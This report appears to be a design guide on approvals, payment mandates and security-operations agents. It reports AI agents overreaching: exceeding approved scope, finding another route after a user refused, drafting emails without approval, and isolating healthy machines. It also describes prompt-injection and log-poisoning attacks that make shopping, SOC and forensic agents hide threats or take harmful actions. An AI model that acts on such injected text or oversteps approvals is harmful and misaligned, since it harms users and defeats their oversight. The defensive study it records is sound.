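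A designer can often move an action from "ask" to "run" by making it reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents with YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user reviews them in one batch. It asks the user in advance only about access to sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as those without it (99 per cent) and interrupted the user less. A travel assistant can similarly save emails as drafts and move files to the trash instead of deleting them. Booking a room with free cancellation is only partly reversible, since the user has to notice any mistake before the deadline.

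People already make similar distinctions. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software for blind users, participants especially wanted the agent to check with them before actions that are hard to undo. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 69 per cent were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56 per cent would never give it full administrative access. Almost all (98 per cent) were more willing to grant read-only access, but an agent that can also send messages could leak what it reads.

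### Why the agent should not decide when to ask

An agent that has read hostile text can't be trusted to decide whether its next action needs approval. Even without an attacker, agents make this decision poorly. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, returning them to the moment before they confirmed an action and asking whether to go ahead. This reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 to 12 percentage points overall. The reduction was 17 to 27 points when the fact that made the action harmful was on the current page, but asking made almost no difference when the agent had read that fact several steps earlier.

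The designer should therefore write the rule into the surrounding program, and should not rely on a model alone to sort the tools either. Yan tested a language model that labelled tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting, from their descriptions. In a simulation of a user who had banned one kind of action, it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools in that category. A model can propose labels for hundreds of tools, but a person has to check the labels on tools that can do damage.

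### What a confirmation has to show

A useful confirmation states the effect of the action, who receives the money or information, the amount, and whether the user can undo it. It should also repeat what the user originally asked for. For the hotel in Lisbon, it might look like this:

```
Book and pay for a room
Hotel A, Lisbon: standard room, 1 guest
9 to 12 March, 3 nights
Pay €495 in total, taxes included, to Hotel A
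Free cancellation until 6 March, no refund after that
Shares your name and email address with Hotel A
You asked for: quiet, near the conference centre, up to €180 a night
[Book]   [Choose another]   [Stop]
```

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much such details help. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a report from the raw invoices and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

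The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact file, recipient and other values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The same, with the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
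| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. People would probably be less alert in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare.

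If a travel assistant made trip.pdf from a passport scan, a confirmation prompt that reads "Send trip.pdf to the hotel" is inadequate. It should also state that the file contains the user's passport number. The *SEAM* result suggests the same need, since the agents there also overlooked facts that were no longer shown to them.

The program has to derive this statement from its own record of what the tools did, because the agent's account may be wrong. In a separate test, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose detected 89 per cent of 120 violations. In the remaining cases, a user could have seen a reassuring summary of a harmful action. Their design also reports when evidence is missing, so a prompt can warn that the program doesn't know what a file contains.

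Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt also explain how to reverse the action. "Free cancellation until 6 March" does this, while a general label such as "medium risk" leaves the user to guess.

### Binding the approval to the action

Attackers can target the approval by falsifying what the person sees, changing the action after the person approves it, or getting the agent to click the approve button, as in Hossen's tests. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for a sound approval. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that the program carries out.

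A "yes" typed in a chat fails the first condition if the agent can write in that chat. A general approval for the session fails the second, because the agent can use it for a different payment. European payment rules address this by tying the payer's code to the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates the code. Signed payment consent, covered in the next section, extends this idea to agents.

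Kodathala and colleagues built a system that meets both conditions:

1. The agent proposes an action. A gateway on a separate machine records the action and all its values in a fixed form.
2. The gateway's own code writes the confirmation from that record. Any explanation from the agent goes in a box marked as untrusted.
3. The user approves on their phone, which signs a cryptographic fingerprint of the record.
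4. The gateway carries out the stored action once, provided that the approval has not expired.

If the hotel raises its price from €495 to €560 while the user is deciding, the approved action no longer matches the offer, so the agent has to ask again.

Existing software often falls short of this. The researchers audited ten systems for running agents and could measure this kind of binding in eight. In four of those, the action could still change after the person had approved it.

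Fifteen language models also acted as approvers. They caught 30 per cent of attacks when shown the agent's own description and 98 per cent when shown the gateway's. They refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so these figures don't measure how well users would do.

Confirming on a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with confirming on the agent's own computer through a prompt displayed by trusted code. A travel company could therefore start with an approval screen in its app, as long as the agent can't write to that screen or press its buttons.

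### Approval fatigue and automated review

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from too many requests for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives some of the most detailed figures on it. Users of the coding agent approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed. Both figures need careful interpretation, because most prompts probably concerned safe commands, and people reject plans they dislike as well as dangerous ones. But a plan is also easier to judge than a command, because it describes a result the user cares about.

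To measure attention more directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

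Having a person check what the automated review let through would have added little. Of the 116 commands it missed, testers refused 6.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why automated review was becoming the default. The testers' own files also weren't at risk, which may have made them less careful. In data from real use, 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions with automated review. But a safety system had already flagged all these sessions, and people may choose manual approval for different kinds of work.

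There is independent evidence that frequent prompts lead people to turn them off. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and in 80 of those reports the user had let the agent act without asking.

In the automated check described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a second model, the reviewer, reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or any content it has fetched. This makes it harder for the agent or a hostile web page to influence the reviewer. The reviewer compares each action with a list of prohibited kinds, looks for exceptions, and then judges whether the user authorised it. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person. Later versions also list actions that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation.

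An earlier version blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases where the agent exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

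Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, found a different weakness when they ran 50 real coding sessions through Claude Code's automated review. In 291 cases, the agents went beyond what their users had previously approved, for instance by deleting a folder in a different project. The review stopped 6 of these actions. It checked for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and deleting a local folder usually isn't. The researchers' own system, ConLeash, detected 278, though they had designed it for this definition of a violation.

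### Why people did better in Yan's study

Yan's study, also from August, seems to contradict Anthropic's. In Yan's study, described earlier, 113 non-programmers supervised a simulated day. Many of the 18 actions involved a trip, and seven were overreach.

| How the system handled each action | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|
| It asked the person every time | 142 of 238 (60%) |
| An automated reviewer allowed it or asked the person | 166 of 308 (54%) |
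| The person's standing rules allowed it, blocked it or asked | 97 of 245 (40%) |

After adjustment, standing rules were 20.1 percentage points behind asking every time and 14.5 points behind automated review. The second gap was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

In Yan's study, people therefore did slightly better alone than with automated review, whereas in Anthropic's they did far worse than the automated check. The main reason is that Anthropic's reviewer could block an action, while Yan's could only allow it or refer it to the person. Yan's reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to people, who then approved 46 per cent of them. The 54 per cent in the table therefore measures only the people's decisions.

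If Yan's reviewer had blocked every action it passed on to a person, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions the task required, including the ride to the airport. That is a good reason to ask about a ride instead of blocking it, but not to ask about a public post that nobody requested.

Yan's participants also did much better than Anthropic's testers. They blocked 60 per cent of overreach, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Yan's prompts were in plain language, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", and supervising the agent was the participants' only job. Seven of their 18 decisions called for a refusal. Anthropic's testers were doing other work and had to notice a single bad command, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones. Neither study separates the effects of these differences.

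The two studies also measured different kinds of mistake. Some of what Yan counted as a failure may have been a sensible choice, because some people want travel insurance, whereas hardly anyone wants a clearly dangerous command to run. When Yan's system asked about every action, 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 7 approved a public post about the trip.

Standing rules did worst mainly because people set most of them to "ask" and then said yes when asked. They approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, including 24 of 56 actions of a type they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Yan's data can't show why they approved them. Participants in all three groups felt in control, so a product team can't treat that feeling as evidence that users are protected.

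For a travel assistant, an automated reviewer is most useful as an extra safeguard that can block an action or require confirmation. It should not be able to approve a payment that the designer's rule leaves to the user.

### Fewer prompts without blanket permission

Many agents offer an "always allow" button to reduce prompts. Wang, Li and Tian object that this quietly widens what the agent may do, and that no product they studied offered a sound way to narrow it again. Michael and Roesner found related problems when they tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the user had set that action to "Needs approval". In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, old sessions kept access to a folder, and the app offered no way to revoke it. ChatGPT's ordinary mode asked about every action covered by a permission, while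 its agent mode opened Gmail through a remote browser without asking.

Of the 21 research proposals reviewed, only six clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later. A travel assistant should list every standing permission on one screen and let the user cancel each one there.

ConLeash offers narrower permissions when an agent makes a request. If the agent wants to email a brochure, for example, the user can allow future emails with files from one folder to one recipient. Li and colleagues tested this with 16 people, 13 of whom said they normally used "always allow" just to stop the prompts. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3 per cent of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 per cent with the ordinary buttons, but each ConLeash permission covered much less. These permissions removed the need for a prompt in 41.9 per cent of the agent's tool calls, and 15 of the 16 people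 preferred ConLeash.

The trial was small, and it measured which permissions people chose and liked, not whether they refused harmful requests more often. But it suggests why Yan's standing rules did so little. Yan's participants had to decide in advance about everything that counts as "spend money", while ConLeash's users were looking at a real request and could extend their answer to similar ones. A traveller can sensibly allow all changes to calendar entries that the assistant created, but would find it much harder to judge whether to always allow payments.

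A program should not infer such permissions from past clicks. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 per cent of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 34 per cent admitted becoming less careful over time. Respondents were probably less careful than they reported. Some interviewees approved requests without much thought when they had a deadline, so repeated approval may reflect haste rather than preference. After several similar approvals, the program can suggest a narrow permission, but the user should have to accept it explicitly.

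Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and found another way to continue, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the earlier refusals. A confirmation should therefore let the user reject either the specific action or the whole approach. If a traveller says they don't want to stay at Hotel B, the assistant should not offer the same hotel through another booking site.

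### From 18 prompts to two confirmations

Yan's simulated day produces 18 prompts if the agent asks about everything. The rule above sorts the same actions as follows:

| Treatment | Actions |
|---|---|
| Run (7) | Search the inbox for trip confirmations; look up the travel time to the airport; add the trip to the calendar; correct the time of an event; draft the itinerary; move a promotional email to the trash; remove a duplicate itinerary |
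| First confirmation (1) | Book a ride to the airport for $35 |
| Second confirmation (3) | Reply to a dinner host; tell a roommate about the ride; send a meeting invitation to a colleague |
| Suggest at the end (3) | Call the airport; add $12 travel insurance; buy a $25 lounge pass |
| Never (4) | Permanently delete an old work timesheet; read bank transactions; read private messages; post publicly about the trip |

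The program checks that the two copies of the itinerary are identical, then moves one to the trash instead of erasing it. The first confirmation shows the ride company, pickup time and place, price and cancellation terms. The second shows each message in full with its recipient, and the user can refuse any of them separately. The program sends the roommate's message only if the ride booking succeeds.

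The three suggestions appear in a closing summary, without an approve button. The user never asked for them, so the agent has no permission to carry them out. If the user wants the insurance, they can request it, and the agent then asks them to approve that purchase.

The agent can group the messages only if the user has requested all three before it asks for confirmation. Otherwise the user confirms up to four times, which is still far fewer than 18.

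Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, about 8 seconds each. If each of the two confirmations took 33 seconds, as the most informative prompts did in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the user would spend 66 seconds in total, less than half as long overall but about four times as long on each decision.

When the agent asked every time, the average participant also let through 2.8 of the seven overreach actions. With this sorting, none of them runs. But nobody has tested the sorting on real users, and sorting is easier when the designer has the complete list of actions. A designer will misplace some actions. A useful action placed under "never" annoys the user, while a harmful one placed under "run" may go unnoticed, so doubtful actions should start under "ask".

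For a longer trip, the assistant may also need to ask the user a question early on. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that people wanted some checks partway through a task, because an early mistake can force them to redo everything that follows. They didn't want to check every step, and they accepted fewer checks when the agent was accurate. For the Lisbon trip, the assistant could show the conference dates it found alongside the first list of flights. The user can then easily correct a wrong date before paying for anything.

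If the user doesn't answer a confirmation request before it expires, the program should treat the silence as a refusal. A traveller might lose a cheap fare this way. In a SOC, waiting can give an intruder time to spread, so a security agent needs a different arrangement for urgent actions.

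## Letting the agent pay within limits

A confirmation protects the user's money only if the agent can't pay without one. An agent that has the user's card number can pay without asking. The number works at almost any shop, for any amount up to the card's limit, until the bank replaces the card. If the model can read the number, hostile text could also get the agent to type it into an attacker's website.

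A card stored in a shop account is only a little safer. In the Comet booking described earlier, the agent used the card in the reporter's Southwest account. It could have paid only Southwest, but it could still have bought the wrong ticket or several tickets. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37 per cent would let it authorise a payment.

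### Three safer ways to pay

In the simplest design, the user takes over at checkout. OpenAI told Travel Weekly that ChatGPT's agent hands sensitive steps such as payment back to the user. The travel company Hopper does something similar for businesses that use its technology. According to PhocusWire, its agents can search for flights and fill a basket, but the user pays on a verified device outside the conversation. This keeps the card details away from the model, but the user has to be available, and a cheap fare may be gone before they respond.

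The Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard from OpenAI and Stripe, uses a payment token, which replaces the card number and works only under set conditions. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a purchase in ChatGPT as follows:

1. The user chooses a card and saves it in ChatGPT.
2. OpenAI sends the card details, with an allowance, directly to the payment company that the merchant uses.
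3. The payment company returns a single-use token.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant, which uses it to charge the card.

In the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* reference, the allowance contains a maximum amount, a currency, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time. For Hotel A in Lisbon, the token might allow one charge of up to €495 within 15 minutes, so it would be almost useless to a thief.

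The allowance limits the amount and merchant but not what is booked, so a token with the right amount and merchant can still pay for the wrong dates. It also offers little protection if the model sets the maximum. The Stripe toolkit in Mellafe Zuvic's audit doesn't check amounts by default, so the surrounding program should copy the amount from the user's confirmation.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the agent may buy and what it may pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the payment companies. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. It requires every check to run in ordinary code, and the screen where the user approves a purchase can't rely on a language model.

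| Design | What limits the payment | Can the agent pay while the user is away? |
|---|---|---|
| The user takes over at checkout | The user's own attention | No |
| Payment token | One merchant, one checkout, a maximum amount and an expiry time | Only if the program may issue a token without asking |
| Signed mandate | The exact basket, or limits on the seller, items, amount and card | Yes, within limits the user has signed |

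People may not use an agent's payment feature even if it is secure. According to PhocusWire, Walmart reported that its conversion rate was three times worse with Instant Checkout, OpenAI's payment feature in ChatGPT, than on its own website.

### A flight and a hotel through AP2

The program has split the Lisbon trip's €900 limit into €360 for the flight and €540 for the hotel. Suppose the agent finds a flight for €340 and a room at Hotel A for €495. The airline and the hotel are separate sellers, so each purchase needs its own checkout mandate and payment mandate.

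A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's card details. A payment processor collects the money for the seller. The user approves purchases on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, which could be a screen in the wallet app.

If the user is present, the hotel purchase works like this:

1. The hotel signs an offer with the room, the dates and the price.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate for that offer and a payment mandate for €495.
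3. The trusted surface shows both to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example. It then signs them with the user's key.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the hotel. The hotel checks that the user approved its current offer, then requests payment.
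6. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same offer and takes the money. The hotel and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a hash of the hotel's offer, a short code that changes if anyone alters the offer, so an attacker can't use the hotel payment for a different basket. The flight purchase follows the same steps. AP2 lets the agent request several mandates at once, so the user can approve the whole trip on one screen.

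Suppose the flight costs €420 today, and the user wants the agent to book the trip if the fare drops. The final basket doesn't exist yet, so the user can't approve it. The agent restates the task as it understands it, and the user signs "open" mandates that contain limits. For the flight, these might name one airline, two acceptable flights, one card and a maximum of €360. For the hotel, they might name Hotels A and C, a standard room and a maximum of €540. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them.

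When the agent finds an offer within the limits, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for the exact purchase and sends them with the open ones.

| Document | Who signs if the user is present | Who signs if the user is away | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate: permitted sellers and items | Not needed | User | Seller |
| Open payment mandate: permitted amount, payees and card | Not needed | User | Credential provider and payment processor |
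| Closed checkout mandate: the final basket | User | Agent | Seller |
| Closed payment mandate: the final payment | User | Agent | Credential provider and payment processor |

If hostile text causes the agent to try to book a €1,200 suite, the agent can sign for it, but the credential provider will refuse to issue a token. A seller unsure whether its offer meets the user's limits can also require the user to approve the purchase directly.

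Where this table says "User", the signer may instead be the company that provides the agent. In one of AP2's two trust models, that company signs with its own key after getting the user's consent. The seller must then trust that the company showed the user the right screen and kept the key away from the model.

#### Where the limits fit travel badly

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines standard limits on sellers and items, and identifies items by something like a stock number. It has no standard limit for travel dates or cancellation terms, so the hotel's identifier for the room would have to specify them. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a seller that doesn't recognise one must refuse the purchase.

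The documentation also defines the maximum amount in cents but, inconsistently, gives it as 100.50 in one example. A limit of €540 is 54,000 cents, and a payment company that read the number 54,000 as euros would allow a charge of €54,000. Developers should test that every party reads the limit in the same unit.

A more serious weakness is that a compromised agent might use one open mandate twice, for example to book both Hotel A and Hotel C for up to €1,080. AP2 requires the ordinary code on the agent's side to prevent this by waiting for a signed rejection before it tries another purchase. Payment companies may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to, so a travel company should choose a credential provider that rejects them.

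AP2 does not link the flight and hotel purchases, so one may succeed and the other fail. The program should book the room with free cancellation before the non-refundable flight. If the flight then sells out, the user can cancel the room.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key approved this exact content and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the user read the screen carefully or that the agent chose the basket honestly.

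In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) demonstrated the problem with a shopping assistant they built on an early version of AP2. Its four agents all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its task was always to find basketball shoes. In one test, a dishonest seller controlled a product description. The assistant ranked that seller's product first in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten trials without it. In six of the attacked trials, the choice clearly contradicted what the user had asked for. The attack worked because the model that ranked the products also read the sellers' text, and the signatures came only afterwards.

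In another test, the attacker was a user trying to get other customers' data. The assistant disclosed it in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt to do so in three more. In a typical failure, it accepted the user's claim to be someone else without checking. This is a confused deputy problem, and the remedy is for ordinary code to take the customer's identity from the login.

The study is small, and two disclosures in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. It also measured rankings rather than completed purchases, and a user who was present would still have had to approve the basket. But a user who sees only the final basket can't tell that a better pair of shoes should have been at the top of the list.

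The later version, v0.2, limits the damage from manipulation but doesn't prevent it. Its documentation assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, and lists poor purchases caused by it as a known threat. The design relies on the seller's signature to protect the offer from tampering and on the user's limits to cap the loss, at €540 for the Lisbon hotel. It also makes the credential provider responsible for checking that an agent may use a card. Debi and colleagues tested the older design, so their figures don't show how well these rules work.

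### Changed prices, cancellations and refunds

If Hotel A raises its price before the purchase is complete, a user who is present has to approve again. If the user is away, a rise from €495 to €560 stops the purchase because the new price is over the limit. A rise to €520 would go through without the user's approval, so the limit should be a price the user would be happy to pay.

AP2 sends the price limit to the payment companies rather than to the seller, which makes it harder for a hotel to charge exactly the maximum. This protection is weaker if the hotel processes its own payments, as AP2 allows.

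Some hotels take payment on arrival, by which time a short-lived token may have expired. An AP2 payment mandate can instead limit the payment to certain dates, such as 9 to 12 March.

AP2's mandates authorise purchases, so cancelling needs separate permission. The program could let the agent cancel one named booking before its free-cancellation deadline. Refunds should go only to the original card, or a hostile message could redirect them to another account. The Agentic Commerce Protocol leaves refunds to the merchant and its payment company, as with any other online purchase.

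A refund also doesn't restore the agent's authority to spend. AP2's optional budget limit adds up approved payments and has no step for subtracting refunds. If the user cancels a €495 room, the agent may need a new mandate to book another. This is inconvenient, but it stops a compromised agent from booking and cancelling repeatedly under one approval.

### Evidence in a disputed charge

A cardholder who disputes a charge can ask their bank to reverse it (a chargeback). If the payment used AP2, an investigator can recompute the hash of the seller's offer, check the signatures and limits, and match the receipts to the mandates. These checks help more with some complaints than with others.

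| Complaint | What the records can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel charged €560 instead of €495 | The price that the user approved | Very little |
| The hotel refused a free cancellation | The cancellation terms, if the signed offer included them | Whether the user cancelled in time |
| The agent booked the wrong dates | That the user approved those dates, or that the booking met the signed limits | Whether the agent misunderstood the request |
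| A dishonest description misled the agent | That the purchase was technically valid | What the agent read and which hotels it rejected |

In the last two cases, the signatures may even count against the user. A travel company should therefore also keep the original request, the search results and the shortlist with the reasons for the ranking. It should make sure signed offers include the cancellation terms, since AP2 doesn't prescribe what an offer contains.

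The evidence may also be hard to collect. The agent and the seller hold the checkout mandate, while the payment companies hold the payment mandate. A bank might therefore have proof of the amount but not of what the user agreed to buy. AP2 has no automatic way to request the missing part, and it doesn't specify how long each company must keep its records.

It doesn't settle who bears the loss either. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls consumers' legal protections murky. A later section covers the separate question of a company's liability for its own assistant.

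### Checking limits where the money moves

Luitel (August 2026) argues in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that a user's limits often don't reach the companies that process the purchase. In his example, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop accepts the order because the user gave the agent access to the account weeks earlier. Only the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. The provider, the shop and the payment service may all have accurate records, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

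Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into a signed set of limits, which the user approves and the shop checks before completing an order. Every company would also store the same short-lived reference number for the task.

AP2 v0.2 already does part of this, since sellers and payment companies must check the signed limits themselves. If the shop in Luitel's example accepted agents' orders only with a mandate, the agent would have no mandate to show. But an agent that can use a logged-in account with a stored card can bypass AP2. A travel company that adopts mandates should also keep its agent out of such accounts.

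Spending limits that cover several purchases are harder to check. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend $300 a month on groceries. A shop that doesn't know about the first three purchases could accept a fourth that takes the total over the limit, even though the payment credential is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

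EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, has proposed a shared record called Intent Services to deal with this. Companies involved in a payment could use it to register, look up and update what the user authorised before, during and after a purchase. The record would address much of Luitel's criticism, but the proposal is still a draft. In November, banks were still discussing how to verify what a shopper had delegated, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

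Until such a record exists, a travel assistant can avoid the problem by giving each purchase its own single-use limit, as in the Lisbon example. The limits of €360 and €540 add up to the user's €900, so neither the airline nor the hotel needs to know what the other has charged.

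## Building a security operations agent that reads attackers' text

To decide whether to close an alert or disconnect a computer from the network, a SOC agent has to read evidence that includes text written by intruders. Its designer should therefore assume that the agent will sometimes treat what an intruder wrote as true.

### One alert from telemetry to response

Suppose at 02:10 a laptop in a hospital's finance department starts an unfamiliar program, which contacts the same outside address every minute. A sensor on the laptop records the program, the firewall records the connections, and both send their records to the SIEM. A detection rule matches the regular connections and raises an alert.

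During triage, the agent looks up the address in services that list malicious sites, finds the laptop's owner in the hospital's inventory, and checks whether similar alerts have had harmless causes. If the alert still looks suspicious, the agent investigates by searching for the email or download that brought the program in and for other machines running it. The possible responses are to block the address, reset the employee's password or isolate the laptop.

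| Stage | What an intruder can write | What an intruder can't easily write |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | The program's name and command line, the web addresses it requests | The firewall's record of which machine connected where, and when |
| Triage | Any of that text that the alert copies, the name of the outside site | The inventory entry for the laptop, the history of earlier alerts |
| Investigation | Email subjects, file names, names of scheduled tasks, usernames tried at login | The mail server's delivery times, the login server's record of success or failure |
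| Response | Free text in the agent's reason for acting | The laptop's identifier in the inventory, the list of protected machines |

An intruder who fully controls the laptop can also falsify its sensor's reports, so those reports need corroboration from another system. Short, structured fields can mislead too. In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington gives the example of an intruder who gives a malicious machine a name that makes it look like a backup server.

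Attackers can write to some of these fields without breaking in. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) assumes an attacker with no account and no access to the network, because public services log web requests and attempted usernames from strangers. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 conference, Seymour traced which attacker-written fields survive ingestion into a production SIEM and reach the agents that read from it. Possible consequences include suppressed detections, decoy investigations and tool calls chosen by the attacker.

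### Three ways the agent can do harm

#### A wrongly closed alert

A wrongly closed alert is hard to notice because analysts rarely look at closed alerts again. Pandey and Bhujang measured how often hostile text could cause this kind of error. They generated synthetic logs, put hostile text into one field of each of 120 malicious entries, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. They tested each of these three tasks with four kinds of attack and four levels of defence, for a total of 48 combinations. The table gives the success rate of the best attack in each case.

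| Task | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked fields and a keyword filter | Marked fields and a fixed set of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the event | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise it | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable. When an attack succeeded, the model usually left it out of the summary or played it down, and seldom called the event benign. A program that searches summaries for the word "benign" would therefore miss nearly all of these failures.

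Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found that attacks on three production models without defences succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average. Combining input filters, firmer instructions and output checks reduced the rate to 8.4 per cent. That is still high for a SOC, because an intruder can generate thousands of log entries and needs only one to work.

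The number of logs given to the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. In Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, attacks on five small open models succeeded in 16.1 per cent of 2,250 runs. When the model had ten logs to summarise, a single hostile entry succeeded in 60.4 per cent of runs. In some of the larger batches, the attack failed only because the search step never passed the hostile entry to the model. Analysts narrow their searches as an investigation proceeds, so the model often gets a small batch when the answer matters most.

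Forensic agents, which collect evidence from a computer after a suspected break-in, have the same weakness. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima used an agent connected to the forensic tool Velociraptor. Text on the compromised computer made the agent report that it had found no threat. Nakajima repeated this attack 800 times across four models and four ways of phrasing the analyst's request. The attack's success rate averaged 3 per cent when the request specified exact steps and a fixed output format, and 47 to 76 per cent for the three looser requests.

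A precise request takes little effort to write, so a SOC should use one. But Nakajima changed the steps and the format together, so the format may not account for all of the improvement. In Pandey and Bhujang's classification test, a fixed set of answers did worse than marking the fields alone, possibly because the program imposed those answers after the model had reached its judgement.

#### A wasted investigation

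Hostile text can also lead analysts to investigate something harmless or contact the attacker. In another of Nakajima's demonstrations, the agent flagged a legitimate Microsoft Edge update task as suspicious and made up reasons for doing so. In *The blind sentinel*, the models wrote summaries directing analysts to report the incident to the attacker's email address. Defenders do the reverse when they set decoys for hacking agents.

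Misdirection mostly wastes analysts' time, though an intruder may use that time to work elsewhere on the network. Nakajima measured success rates only for hiding evidence, so it is unclear how often misdirection works.

#### A harmful response action

The most serious failures happen when the agent can change the systems it defends. Nguyen calls this actuator hijacking and demonstrated it on a deployed detection system that sent a model's decisions straight to the firewall. The attacker had no access to the SOC and could only generate activity that the system would log. In three of eight scenarios the system carried out a harmful action, and in one of those it blocked its own network's gateway.

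Hostile text can do harm without containing a command. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied agents that repair faults in computer systems (*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*). False error records led the agents to a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and then to a fix that made the system less secure, such as installing an old version of a database with a known flaw. A filter that searches for instructions has little to detect in text that suggests a false diagnosis, and filters from Microsoft and Meta failed to stop the attacks.

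Agents also readily isolate healthy machines. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested four models on 40 simulated intrusions each. The agents could isolate computers, block domains and reset accounts, actions Barnes calls containment.

| Model | Incidents in which it contained anything | Incidents with at least one wrong containment | Containments that followed a check of trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
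| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat correctly, but they often contained healthy systems too. The most effective kind of hostile text influenced their actions in 15 to 25 per cent of cases. Much of the remaining unnecessary containment was therefore probably overreach.

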